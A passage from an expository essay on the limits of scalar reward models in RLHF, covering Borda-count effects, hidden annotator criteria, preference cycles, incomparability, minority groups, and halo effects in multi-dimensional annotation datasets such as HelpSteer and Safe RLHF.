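Adding another response can help B, though. Suppose D is a slightly worse version of B, with a utility of 0.8 on both criteria. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins every comparison with D, 60% of those with C and 40% of those with A. B's Borda count rises to 0.63, against 0.58 for A, so the safe partial answer ranks first even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable compromises over polarizing responses, but in this example it does so only when the set also includes a slightly worse version of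 the compromise. They also warn that language models produce many near-duplicates of the same answer, so the learned reward can depend on how often each kind of answer appears in the sample.

Many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A, the harmful answer, wins all its contests with or without D, so it ranks first under this rule in both cases.

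It would be natural to blame the Bradley-Terry formula and look for a better one, but the labels themselves don't contain enough information. If B had a utility of 0.1 on both criteria instead of 0.9, every annotator would make the same choices among A, B and C, yet B would have the lowest expected utility. No method can put B first in one case and last in the other when the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version: for any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some case in which it misorders the responses by expected utility. (Expected utility also needs someone to decide that a point of helpfulness is worth as much as a point of harmlessness.)

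Ranking responses by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by expected utility, even when most labels agree with expected utility on every pair. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the first response is worth 10 in 60% of judgments and 0 in the rest. The second is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and the third is always worth 2. The first has the highest expected utility and beats each of the others 60% of the time, but the second has a higher Borda count because it beats the third 90% of the time.

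Ordinary carelessness is less of a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators' errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then, under a mild further condition, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as expected utility. A change of criterion differs from these errors because it affects some responses much more than others, moving A from 1 to 0 but leaving B at 0.9.

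### Detecting a hidden criterion

To detect this kind of conflict, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If some labels strongly favour a response and others strongly oppose it, the model can fit them by giving the response a large $s$. A second, "categorical" version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread in either version represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it need not shrink as more data come in.

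The method yields a measure of how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores across responses}}{\text{that variance} + \text{average variance within a response}}$$

A value of 1 means that the response text accounts for all the variation. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from something outside the reward model's input.

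Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own value, and the rest are worth either twice their value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The option 0.9 therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 but wins only half of its comparisons, whereas 0.7 wins 80%. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts, and the distributional version correctly assigned a large spread to the options above 0.8.

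They then turned to HH-RLHF. Reward models trained on the original labels worked out from the prompt which criterion applied, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. (GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion.) The resulting $r^2$ values were:

| Labels used in training | Mean-and-variance version | Categorical version |
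|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, combining the criteria lowered $r^2$ below its value for either criterion alone. An ordinary scalar reward model correctly predicted 72.6% of the helpfulness test labels after training on helpfulness alone, 68.2% after training on both kinds of label, and 49.5%, no better than guessing, after training on harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate from the distribution made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training.

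These results show that the method can detect a hidden criterion, but they are weaker evidence about the original dataset, because relabelling created much of the problem. The first attempt is mild evidence for the scalar reward, because it shows that when the prompt reveals which criterion applies, one score can follow helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on dangerous ones. There is no natural threshold for a low $r^2$, since the two versions give quite different values for the same labels.

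$r^2$ also does not measure interdependence. A rater who consistently prefers detail only in accurate answers has interdependent preferences, but they depend only on the text, so $r^2$ could in principle be close to 1. Two raters with separable preferences can lower $r^2$ by disagreeing about detail.

### Cycles

Suppose a rater compares two responses by choosing the one that is better on more dimensions. Three responses have these levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in that order:

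- X: (3, 2, 1)
- Y: (2, 1, 3)
- Z: (1, 3, 2)

Suppose a rater compares responses on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and prefers whichever response is better on at least two of the three. If X beats Y on helpfulness and honesty, Y beats Z on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Z beats X on honesty and harmlessness, then the rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A single reward $r$ can't represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy $r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X)$, which is impossible.

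This rater's preferences have no interdependence between dimensions. When two responses are equal on some dimensions, those dimensions don't affect the count, so the choice depends only on the others, and the independence condition holds for every group of dimensions. But the preferences are not transitive, and the theory of separable preferences assumes that they are.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the cycle gives X, Y and Z the same score, because each wins one comparison and loses one. It therefore predicts that each side of a comparison has a 50% chance of winning, even though the rater decides that comparison the same way every time.

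The same cycle can arise even when every annotator ranks the responses consistently. Three annotators might each care about one dimension. The one who cares about helpfulness ranks the responses X, Y, Z; the one who cares about honesty ranks them Z, X, Y; and the one who cares about harmlessness ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

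*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. Under assumptions the paper describes as mild, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A single cycle rules out an exact score, so the result doesn't show how many comparisons the best available score would get wrong. If the only cycles are among a few mediocre responses, they may do little harm.

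*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by training a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. This model can represent a cycle because it doesn't score each response separately. There may then be no best response, so the paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a way of choosing responses that no other way beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that means choosing X, Y and Z a third of the time each.

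An example with three groups of people illustrates the difference between maximizing a scalar reward and finding a Nash equilibrium. Each group strongly prefers one of three responses to another and is indifferent about the other pairs, and the groups' preferences together form a cycle. If one group makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, a scalar reward slightly favours one response, so maximizing it without a penalty always produces that response. The Nash equilibrium produces the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A small change in group sizes can switch the scalar method to a different response but only slightly changes the equilibrium.

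Whether the mixture is better depends on the responses. Varying the style of an answer at random seems harmless, but an assistant that gives dangerous instructions a third of the time because a third of annotators liked them would be worse than one that never does. It is also unclear how often individual annotators have cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long studied whether people have intransitive preferences, and that a population's preferences can be cyclic even if those of its individual members aren't.

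### Responses that an annotator cannot rank

Completeness can fail too. An annotator comparing a blunt, honest reply to a grieving user with a kind, evasive one may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly improved version of the blunt reply would be better than the kind one. So if the annotator still can't decide after the improvement, the original replies were not tied. A score can't represent this, because it would have to give both versions of the blunt reply the same score as the kind one while scoring the improved version higher than the original.

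In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let annotators answer that two options are "incomparable", in addition to preferring either one or finding them equivalent. They observe that developers commonly treat an annotator's failure to choose as irrational and discard the comparison. This loses useful information about where the dimensions conflict.

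Once preferences need not be complete, decision theorists can represent them with several utilities instead of one, and a clear preference then requires one option to be at least as good on every dimension and better on some. Drago and colleagues build a version of the Bradley-Terry model on this idea. For $d$ dimensions, let $\delta$ be the list of differences in utility between the two options. Each of the four answers has a score:

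- the first option is better: half the sum of the differences
- the second option is better: minus half the sum
- equivalent: a constant $\alpha$
- incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{d}$ times the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant $\beta$

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Suppose there are two dimensions, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the first option leads by 2 points on both dimensions, the annotator prefers it about 73% of the time. If it leads by 2 points on one dimension and trails by 2 on the other, the differences have a standard deviation of 2, and the annotator answers "incomparable" about 82% of the time. A scalar model of the sum would treat the second case as an even choice.

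The richer model is harder to train. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, no model that gives the right answer in the extreme cases can have a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every answer. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in this sense, so when each response can have its own score, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Their approach also assumes that the designers know the number of dimensions. Because it adds up the differences to decide clear preferences, it wouldn't capture an annotator whose preference on one dimension reverses depending on the level of another.

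A common reply to incomparability is that annotators can often compare two responses even without a shared scale for the qualities involved. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the respect in which people compare two things a "covering consideration." For example, someone may not know how many units of help are worth one unit of harm, but still judge that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it. On this view, developers should ask annotators which response better serves some overall aim, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trying to convert one into the other.

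This reply is convincing for the bomb, where nearly everyone agrees. It is weaker for the blunt and kind replies to the grieving user, because an annotator may be just as unable to say which is better for humanity. Annotators may also interpret a broad aim differently, and their interpretations then become a hidden context. If they do all reach a verdict, the result is an overall judgment, which a scalar can represent as long as the verdicts are transitive.

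### Annotators who want different things

The Borda theorem also applies when the pooled labels come from annotators who disagree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on how badly a single reward serves a particular group.

When a population contains groups with different preferences, pooling their comparisons produces a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities. Suppose a minority of 20% chooses a concise response over a long one 80% of the time, and the other 80% of people choose it 20% of the time. The pooled probability is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%, which is 48 percentage points below the minority's probability but only 12 above the majority's.

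With two groups, the pooled figure always differs from a group's own by the difference between the groups multiplied by the other group's share. Chakraborty and colleagues carry this through to the finished language model. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward it loses, by its own reward function and after the penalty for moving away from the starting model, when it gets the common model instead of one trained for that group alone. They prove that for a group $u$,

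$$\text{gap} \ge C \cdot \frac{\big(1 - \eta(u)\big)\,\epsilon}{\beta^2}$$

Here, $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. With more than two, $\epsilon$ is positive only if group $u$ differs from some reference group more than every other group does. The positive constant $C$ depends on factors such as the maximum size of the reward model's features and how well the data cover them. The guaranteed gap is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

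The theorem assumes that each group's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and that all the groups' rewards are combinations of the same fixed features. It also assumes unlimited data and a language model that reaches the exact optimum. These are strong assumptions, but a more basic limitation is that the common model's gap is measured against a model tailored to a single group. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, any model that treats them alike will disappoint at least one of them, however many rewards were used to train it. The result therefore reflects giving everyone the same model as much as using a single reward.

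*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) avoids this objection by using the population's average reward as the standard. It proves that for any RLHF algorithm, there is some population for which the learned rewards are arbitrarily far from the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown only that every algorithm sometimes fails to recover the average exactly.

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate their theorem with film reviews. In their example, the majority wants positive reviews and hardly cares about length, while the minority wants short reviews and doesn't care how positive they are. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short. Yet the two preferences don't conflict, since a short, positive review would please everyone. If a 20% minority chose the shorter review 90% of the time and everyone else chose at random, the shorter review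 would still be chosen in 58% of the pooled labels, and the reward for brevity would be small but positive. The experiment therefore seems to show one group's preference getting too little weight, rather than preferences that no single review could satisfy.

*MaxMin-RLHF* learns several reward functions, infers which annotators fit each one, and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. This still produces one model for everyone, with an explicit rule for resolving disagreements. A later approach, low-rank reward modelling, builds each person's reward from a small set of shared reward functions, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes as a way to capture the variety in a population. Each person's reward is still a scalar, but it now depends on who the annotator is.

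### Preferences of different strengths

A majority can also outvote people who have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a minor nuisance and lose 1 point, while 20% gain 20 points, including it is worth 3.2 points per user on average. Users labelling the responses would still prefer to leave it out by four to one.

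The problem remains even if everyone agrees on which response to each prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two language models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Suppose one developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second. Their comparison labels would be identical, so any algorithm that learns only from those labels must pick the same model for both and will be wrong for one. Therefore, no such algorithm can always find the model a developer most prefers.

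Bradley-Terry scores can't show how much better one response is than another, because they reflect only how reliably people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that removing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would count as equally large improvements, since nearly everyone would prefer the better response in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which isn't enough to tell how consistent people would be about that pair.

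Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from HH-RLHF and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The annotators reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across annotators, then trained models so that differences in reward matched these amounts.

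In one experiment, annotators compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge a whole model. Training with the amounts selected the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training with the amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time, and ordinary DPO 33%. This is the most direct evidence for the proposal because it tests the methods against annotators' preferences between models.

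The results from full training were more modest. On held-out comparisons, the model trained on payment amounts chose the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each comparison by what annotators said they would pay raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The model did better than DPO where the responses differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is the intended pattern, but several of these figures are close to or below chance, so neither model predicted people's choices well. The payments were also hypothetical, and people don't always pay what they say they would.

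The theory behind the method also assumes separability. Whitfill and Slocum represent the developer's preference between models as a sum of average rewards over prompts, so the value of improving one answer can't depend on how the model answers another prompt. This assumption doesn't fit a developer who thinks a single dangerous answer would make the whole model unusable, however good the rest.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response would solve the earlier example of the dangerous request. Those who judge helpfulness would rate A 0.1 above B, and those who judge harmlessness would rate B 0.9 above A. With 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, B comes out ahead by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which equals its lead in expected utility. A single reward fitted to these differences would rank B, the safe partial answer, first, although the labels still wouldn't record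 which criterion each annotator used.

This works only if 0.1 means the same to both kinds of annotator, and dividing by each person's standard deviation doesn't guarantee that. The method also gives more influence to people who express extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Annotators who realize this could exaggerate to sway the result. Annotators can answer ordinary comparisons strategically too, since voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, but a single comparison limits each annotator to one vote.

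## Rating each dimension separately: agreement, correlation and halo effects

When annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response to another, their answer still combines all the dimensions. In decoupled annotation, they judge each dimension separately. A test of separability needs these separate judgments because it compares what people prefer at different levels of helpfulness, honesty or harm. The judgments are useful for this only if annotators can keep the dimensions distinct.

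### How decoupled annotation works

A scheme that Dai, Pan and colleagues describe in *Safe RLHF* (2023) has two stages:

1. **Safety labels.** An annotator reads a prompt together with one response and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and misinformation about safety. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
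2. **Two rankings.** The annotator then sees two responses to the same prompt and ranks them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The guidelines tie helpfulness to clarity, relevance and quality, and treat it as distinct from harmlessness.

Each prompt had three to six responses, so there were 3 to 15 pairs per prompt, and every pair had two rankings and two safety labels. In one example, the prompt is "How to become a serial killer". One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a fuller, better organized answer. The refusal ranks higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness.

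To compare separate rankings with a single overall preference, Dai and colleagues also collected overall preferences on responses from the first round of the project. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of the safety rankings. Annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so agreement on overall preferences was about 23% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 38% for helpfulness and 33% for safety. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels themselves. They agreed with the annotators on at least 90% of the separate rankings and less than 80% of the overall preferences.

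### Why higher agreement does not prove separability

A hidden trade-off would produce this pattern. Suppose all annotators agree about which response is more helpful and which is more harmless, and the two rankings conflict on 40% of pairs. On those pairs, half the annotators prefer the more helpful response and half prefer the more harmless one. Two annotators chosen at random would agree on every separate ranking, but their overall preferences would agree on only 80% of pairs, made up of the 60% without a conflict and half of the other 40%.

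But the annotators might also agree more on the separate rankings because those questions are more precise. Annotators asked "Which response is better?" have to decide for themselves what "better" means, whereas the separate rankings came with definitions and examples. Dai and colleagues kept only 70 of about 200 candidates, after a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. They also checked a sample of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. The overall preferences averaged below 80% on similar checks, so if the researchers enforced the 90% rule only for the separate rankings, that would explain part of the gap.

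Even if a hidden trade-off explained the whole gap, that would not show that preferences are separable. The rankings record which response has a higher level on each dimension, while separability concerns how people's preferences depend on those levels. Suppose half the annotators want detail only in accurate answers and the other half always want it. They could agree perfectly about which answer is more detailed and which is more accurate, but sometimes disagree about which is better overall. Annotators who only weighed the dimensions differently would show the same pattern.

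Narrower questions do not always raise agreement, either. For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four narrower qualities. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. This version counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point one.

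| Rating | Agreement in the first batch | Agreement in the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Annotators agreed more about helpfulness than about coherence, complexity or verbosity. The lower agreement on coherence is partly due to using kappa, which tends to be low when nearly everything gets the same score. Most responses in the final dataset were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. The ratings also did not involve the conflict that Dai and colleagues studied, since annotators flagged unsafe content instead of weighing it against usefulness.

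The rise between the two columns shows how much label processing affects agreement. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, kept the three closest ratings of each response and dropped prompts where helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. They discarded about half of all annotations. Kappa for helpfulness therefore rose partly because they selected for agreement on it.

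### Same qualities, different winners

Two people can see the same qualities in a pair of responses and still disagree about which response they prefer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies language models used as judges, but it includes a small test with seven people. In one case, they compared two drafts of a business email offering to write the first version of a contract. All seven found the longer draft warmer and the shorter draft more direct. Six found the longer draft more persuasive, and one gave no verdict on persuasiveness. Yet three preferred the longer draft overall, and four preferred the shorter one.

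This case is one of 23 that Cao and colleagues selected, 21 of them because language models disagreed about the winner. The longer email also breaks off mid-sentence in the source dataset, which some people may have held against it. Across the 23 cases, when two people both gave a verdict, they agreed 92% of the time on individual qualities and 62% of the time on the overall winner, but Cao and colleagues asked about only two or three chosen qualities per case. There were exceptions, such as a pair of responses describing hobbies, where people agreed more about the winner (67%) than about the qualities (58%).

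People judged which response had *more* of a quality, not whether more was better. Someone can recognize that the short email is more direct and dislike it for being blunt. We therefore can't tell from the votes on warmth and directness why people split 3–4. They may have weighted the two qualities differently, some may have seen directness as a fault in this kind of email, or people's view of directness may have depended on how warm the email was.

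The main study is much larger, with 21 language models comparing about 50,000 pairs of responses on 87 qualities. Its main analysis excludes two models because they favoured whichever response came second. When two of the remaining models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities. This figure covers only the 22% of comparisons in which both models gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. If "no clear difference" also counts as an answer, the result reverses, and the models agree less on the qualities (kappa 0.43) than on overall preferences (kappa 0.49).

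The average also hides low agreement on some qualities that strongly affect the verdict. In an analysis of all 21 models, when two models chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Some disagreements over the winner are therefore probably about the facts, and changing how the models weigh the dimensions would not resolve those.

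### Ratings that rise and fall together

Separate ratings can be highly correlated even when each has its own definition. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, collected the same five ratings for 37,120 responses from about 200 annotators. The correlations with helpfulness in the two datasets were:

| Rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
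| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525²) of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that all four ratings together account for 73.0%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore add almost nothing to a linear prediction of helpfulness that already includes correctness, even though coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness.

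Wang and colleagues interpret the changes in HelpSteer2 as changes in what annotators care about. They suggest that correctness matters more once nearly all responses are coherent, and that verbosity influences annotators less than before. The datasets differ in too many other ways to support this interpretation. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, whereas HelpSteer2 combined the ratings of three, which removes some random error and so tends to raise correlations. HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger models and were about three times as long. Its coherence ratings vary less, which tends to weaken their correlations with other ratings, however much annotators care about coherence.

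The low correlation for verbosity (0.06) could mean that annotators do not care about length, but it is also compatible with interdependence. Extra detail might make correct answers more helpful and wrong answers less helpful, in which case the two effects could cancel out across the dataset.

The high correlation between correctness and helpfulness has at least three possible explanations.

**The qualities occur together.** HelpSteer2's responses came from human writers and from language models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, so the stronger sources may have written answers that were both more correct and more helpful.

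The definitions of the dimensions overlap. Wang and colleagues define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so an answer that leaves out half of what the user needs should lose points for both correctness and helpfulness. They also propose that helpfulness can be assessed by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so they didn't intend it to be independent of them.

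The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more strongly than he thought the qualities themselves could. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson demonstrated the effect in an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect* (1977). Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating.

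A response's fluency and confidence could similarly affect ratings of its accuracy. This could have happened in HelpSteer2, because the same annotator gave all five ratings of a response. In a follow-up study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses on every quality and then chose the one they preferred overall. The strength and direction of these preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings.

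The correlation of 0.90 may mean that helpfulness is nearly all that matters for the overall preference. But annotators had just given two scores, and may have wanted their choice to be consistent with them. An early liking for one response could also have influenced both the scores and the choice. The scores did not fully determine the choice, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

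### What correlated ratings cost

High correlations make it hard to measure how much each dimension matters. Suppose a researcher uses linear regression to predict overall preference scores from ratings of helpfulness and correctness. The variance of the estimated weight on helpfulness is

$$\text{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses, $s^2$ is the variance of the helpfulness ratings, $\sigma^2$ is the variance in preference that the two ratings leave unexplained, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the ratings. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when the ratings are uncorrelated. At HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943, it is

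$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.943^2} \approx 9.0$$

The variance is nine times as large, so the margin of error is three times as large. A weight that the researcher could have estimated as 0.5 ± 0.1 with uncorrelated ratings becomes 0.5 ± 0.3, and the researcher needs nine times as many responses to restore the original precision. The researcher would need 3.7 times as many at HelpSteer's correlation of 0.85, but only 1.3 times as many at the 0.50 correlation between coherence and helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

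Tests for interdependence also need responses that are good on one dimension and bad on the other, and these are rare when ratings are highly correlated. If two ratings correlate at 0.943 and are roughly normally distributed, only about 11% of responses will be above the median on one and below it on the other, compared with half if the ratings were uncorrelated. A dataset of 21,000 responses may therefore contain far fewer useful ones than its size suggests.

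More data can make up for imprecise ratings, but it can't remove a halo effect, which could even hide interdependence. For example, a rater who dislikes detail in fabricated answers should still score a detailed fabrication high for detail. If their dislike leads them to score it low instead, their overall preference will appear to rise with the detail rating in both accurate and fabricated answers. A simple sum of the ratings might then fit well, because the detail rating already depends on accuracy.

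### Separating the explanations

Researchers can change the way they collect ratings and see what happens to the correlations. The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to the study | The qualities occur together | The definitions overlap | Halo effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different annotators rate different dimensions | Correlation remains | Correlation remains | Correlation falls |
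| Random order of questions | Little change | Little change | Earlier ratings may pull later ones towards them |
| Edit a response on one dimension | Other ratings stay the same | Ratings that share part of the definition change | Even unrelated ratings change |

If one person rates only helpfulness and another only correctness, neither person's own impression of a response can affect both ratings. But correlations also fall simply because two people disagree more than one person does with themselves. Researchers can estimate how much of the drop comes from this disagreement by having several people rate each dimension.

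In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.85, and the same person gave both ratings for each response. A check for halo effects could compare this with the correlation between different people's ratings. In the first batch of HelpSteer2, agreement between different people was about 0.47 for helpfulness and for correctness. If we treat this as a correlation and assume that different people's errors are independent, one person's helpfulness ratings could have a correlation of at most about 0.47 with another person's correctness ratings, even if the two dimensions were identical. The gap between 0.47 and 0.85 would then have to come from something that one person brings to both ratings.

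This calculation is only suggestive, because it uses the agreement figure from a different dataset, and HelpSteer's annotators may have agreed more. The gap may also have a cause other than a halo effect. An annotator who mistakes a true claim for a false one will lower both ratings, which would be the right response if the claim were false. HelpSteer2 has at least three people rate every dimension of each response, which allows a proper comparison of same-rater and cross-rater correlations.

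Using different annotators for each dimension would not remove a halo effect that all annotators share. If polished writing makes everyone overestimate accuracy, ratings of writing and accuracy will still correlate.

Annotators could rate correctness before coherence for a random half of the responses, and coherence first for the rest. If finding a factual error first makes them mark down the writing's clarity, coherence ratings will be lower when they rate correctness first. A general impression formed before the first question would affect both orders equally, so finding no order effect is weak evidence against a halo.

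The order of the responses matters too. In the follow-up to HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They could not tell whether stronger models had written more of the second responses or whether annotators favoured what they had read last. Assigning the positions at random would have distinguished these explanations.

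**Edited responses.** Testing raters with edited responses comes closest to the experiment with the warm and cold teacher. A researcher takes a clear, accurate answer and changes one date to a wrong one. The correctness rating should fall, and helpfulness may fall too, because a wrong answer is less useful. But HelpSteer defines coherence as consistency and clarity of expression, and a wrong date need not affect either. If the coherence rating also falls, the likely cause is a halo effect. The edit must change nothing else about the answer, which is easier to ensure with a date than with a quality like warmth.

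*JudgeProfile* contains a hint of a halo effect, although Cao and colleagues did not set out to test for one. Pairs of language models agreed on 91.9% of the qualities when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different ones. Among the seven people, pairs agreed on 92.2% and 89.9%. These gaps could mean that liking a response improved its ratings on everything, but they could also mean that the judges first saw the qualities differently and chose different winners as a result. The language models answered each question in a separate session, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another, but the same overall impression could still have formed in each session and influenced the answer.

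### Can annotators judge helpfulness apart from harm?

Decoupled annotation assumes that judging helpfulness while ignoring harm makes sense to annotators. In early discussions with the annotation team for *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers could have trouble understanding "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so they wrote two guides to help them. The agreement figures show that selected, trained people can apply the distinction fairly consistently, but not that untrained people think about responses this way.

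Whether the distinction works may depend on who would be harmed. If a user asks how to hurt a neighbour, the harm falls on the neighbour, and an annotator can judge which instructions would better serve the user's purpose without approving of that purpose. But suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child, and one response confidently states a dangerous dose. The response is clear, relevant and direct, all of which the guidelines count as helpful. It is also useless to the parent because it would hurt the child, so an annotator who tries to ignore the harm has to ignore the main reason the answer is unhelpful.

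A narrower definition of helpfulness would help. Raters can judge which response does more of what the user literally asked for, even when the request is malicious. But this measures compliance with the request, whereas helpfulness as Askell and colleagues defined it already excludes harmful help. If developers subtract a harm score from a helpfulness score based on Askell and colleagues' definition, they count the same harm twice.

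Researchers could test whether harm affects annotators' helpfulness ratings even when they are told to ignore it. They could show two groups of annotators the same instructions for mixing chemicals, telling one group that the user is a chemistry teacher preparing a demonstration and the other that the user has threatened a neighbour. If the instructions are equally clear and complete for both purposes, lower helpfulness ratings from the second group would mean that harm had affected their ratings.

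## Experiments that test separability with controlled responses

Datasets with highly correlated ratings contain few responses that are good on one dimension and bad on another. A researcher who writes the responses can produce as many of each combination as the test needs and change one thing at a time.

### Four answers to every prompt

Suppose we want to know whether people's preference for detail depends on accuracy. For each prompt we write an answer for every combination of levels, which makes this a factorial design. If the prompt asks why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, the four answers might be:

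| | Accurate | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed** | It fell in November 1940, four months after opening, when a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until suspender cables snapped. | It fell in November 1940, four months after opening, when a magnitude 6.1 earthquake cracked the east tower and the deck slid into the water. |
| **Vague** | Wind brought it down. | An earthquake brought it down. |

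The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Write four such answers for each of several dozen prompts, since one prompt can only tell us about bridges.
2. Have a separate group rate every answer for detail and for accuracy, to check that each edit changed only its own dimension.
3. Show annotators two answers with the same accuracy and ask which is better overall. Each annotator gets accurate pairs for some prompts and fabricated pairs for others, at random. This prevents the false reversal that arises when people who like detail happen to see mostly accurate answers.
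4. Randomize which answer comes first.
5. Ask each annotator some of the questions twice, with other questions in between.

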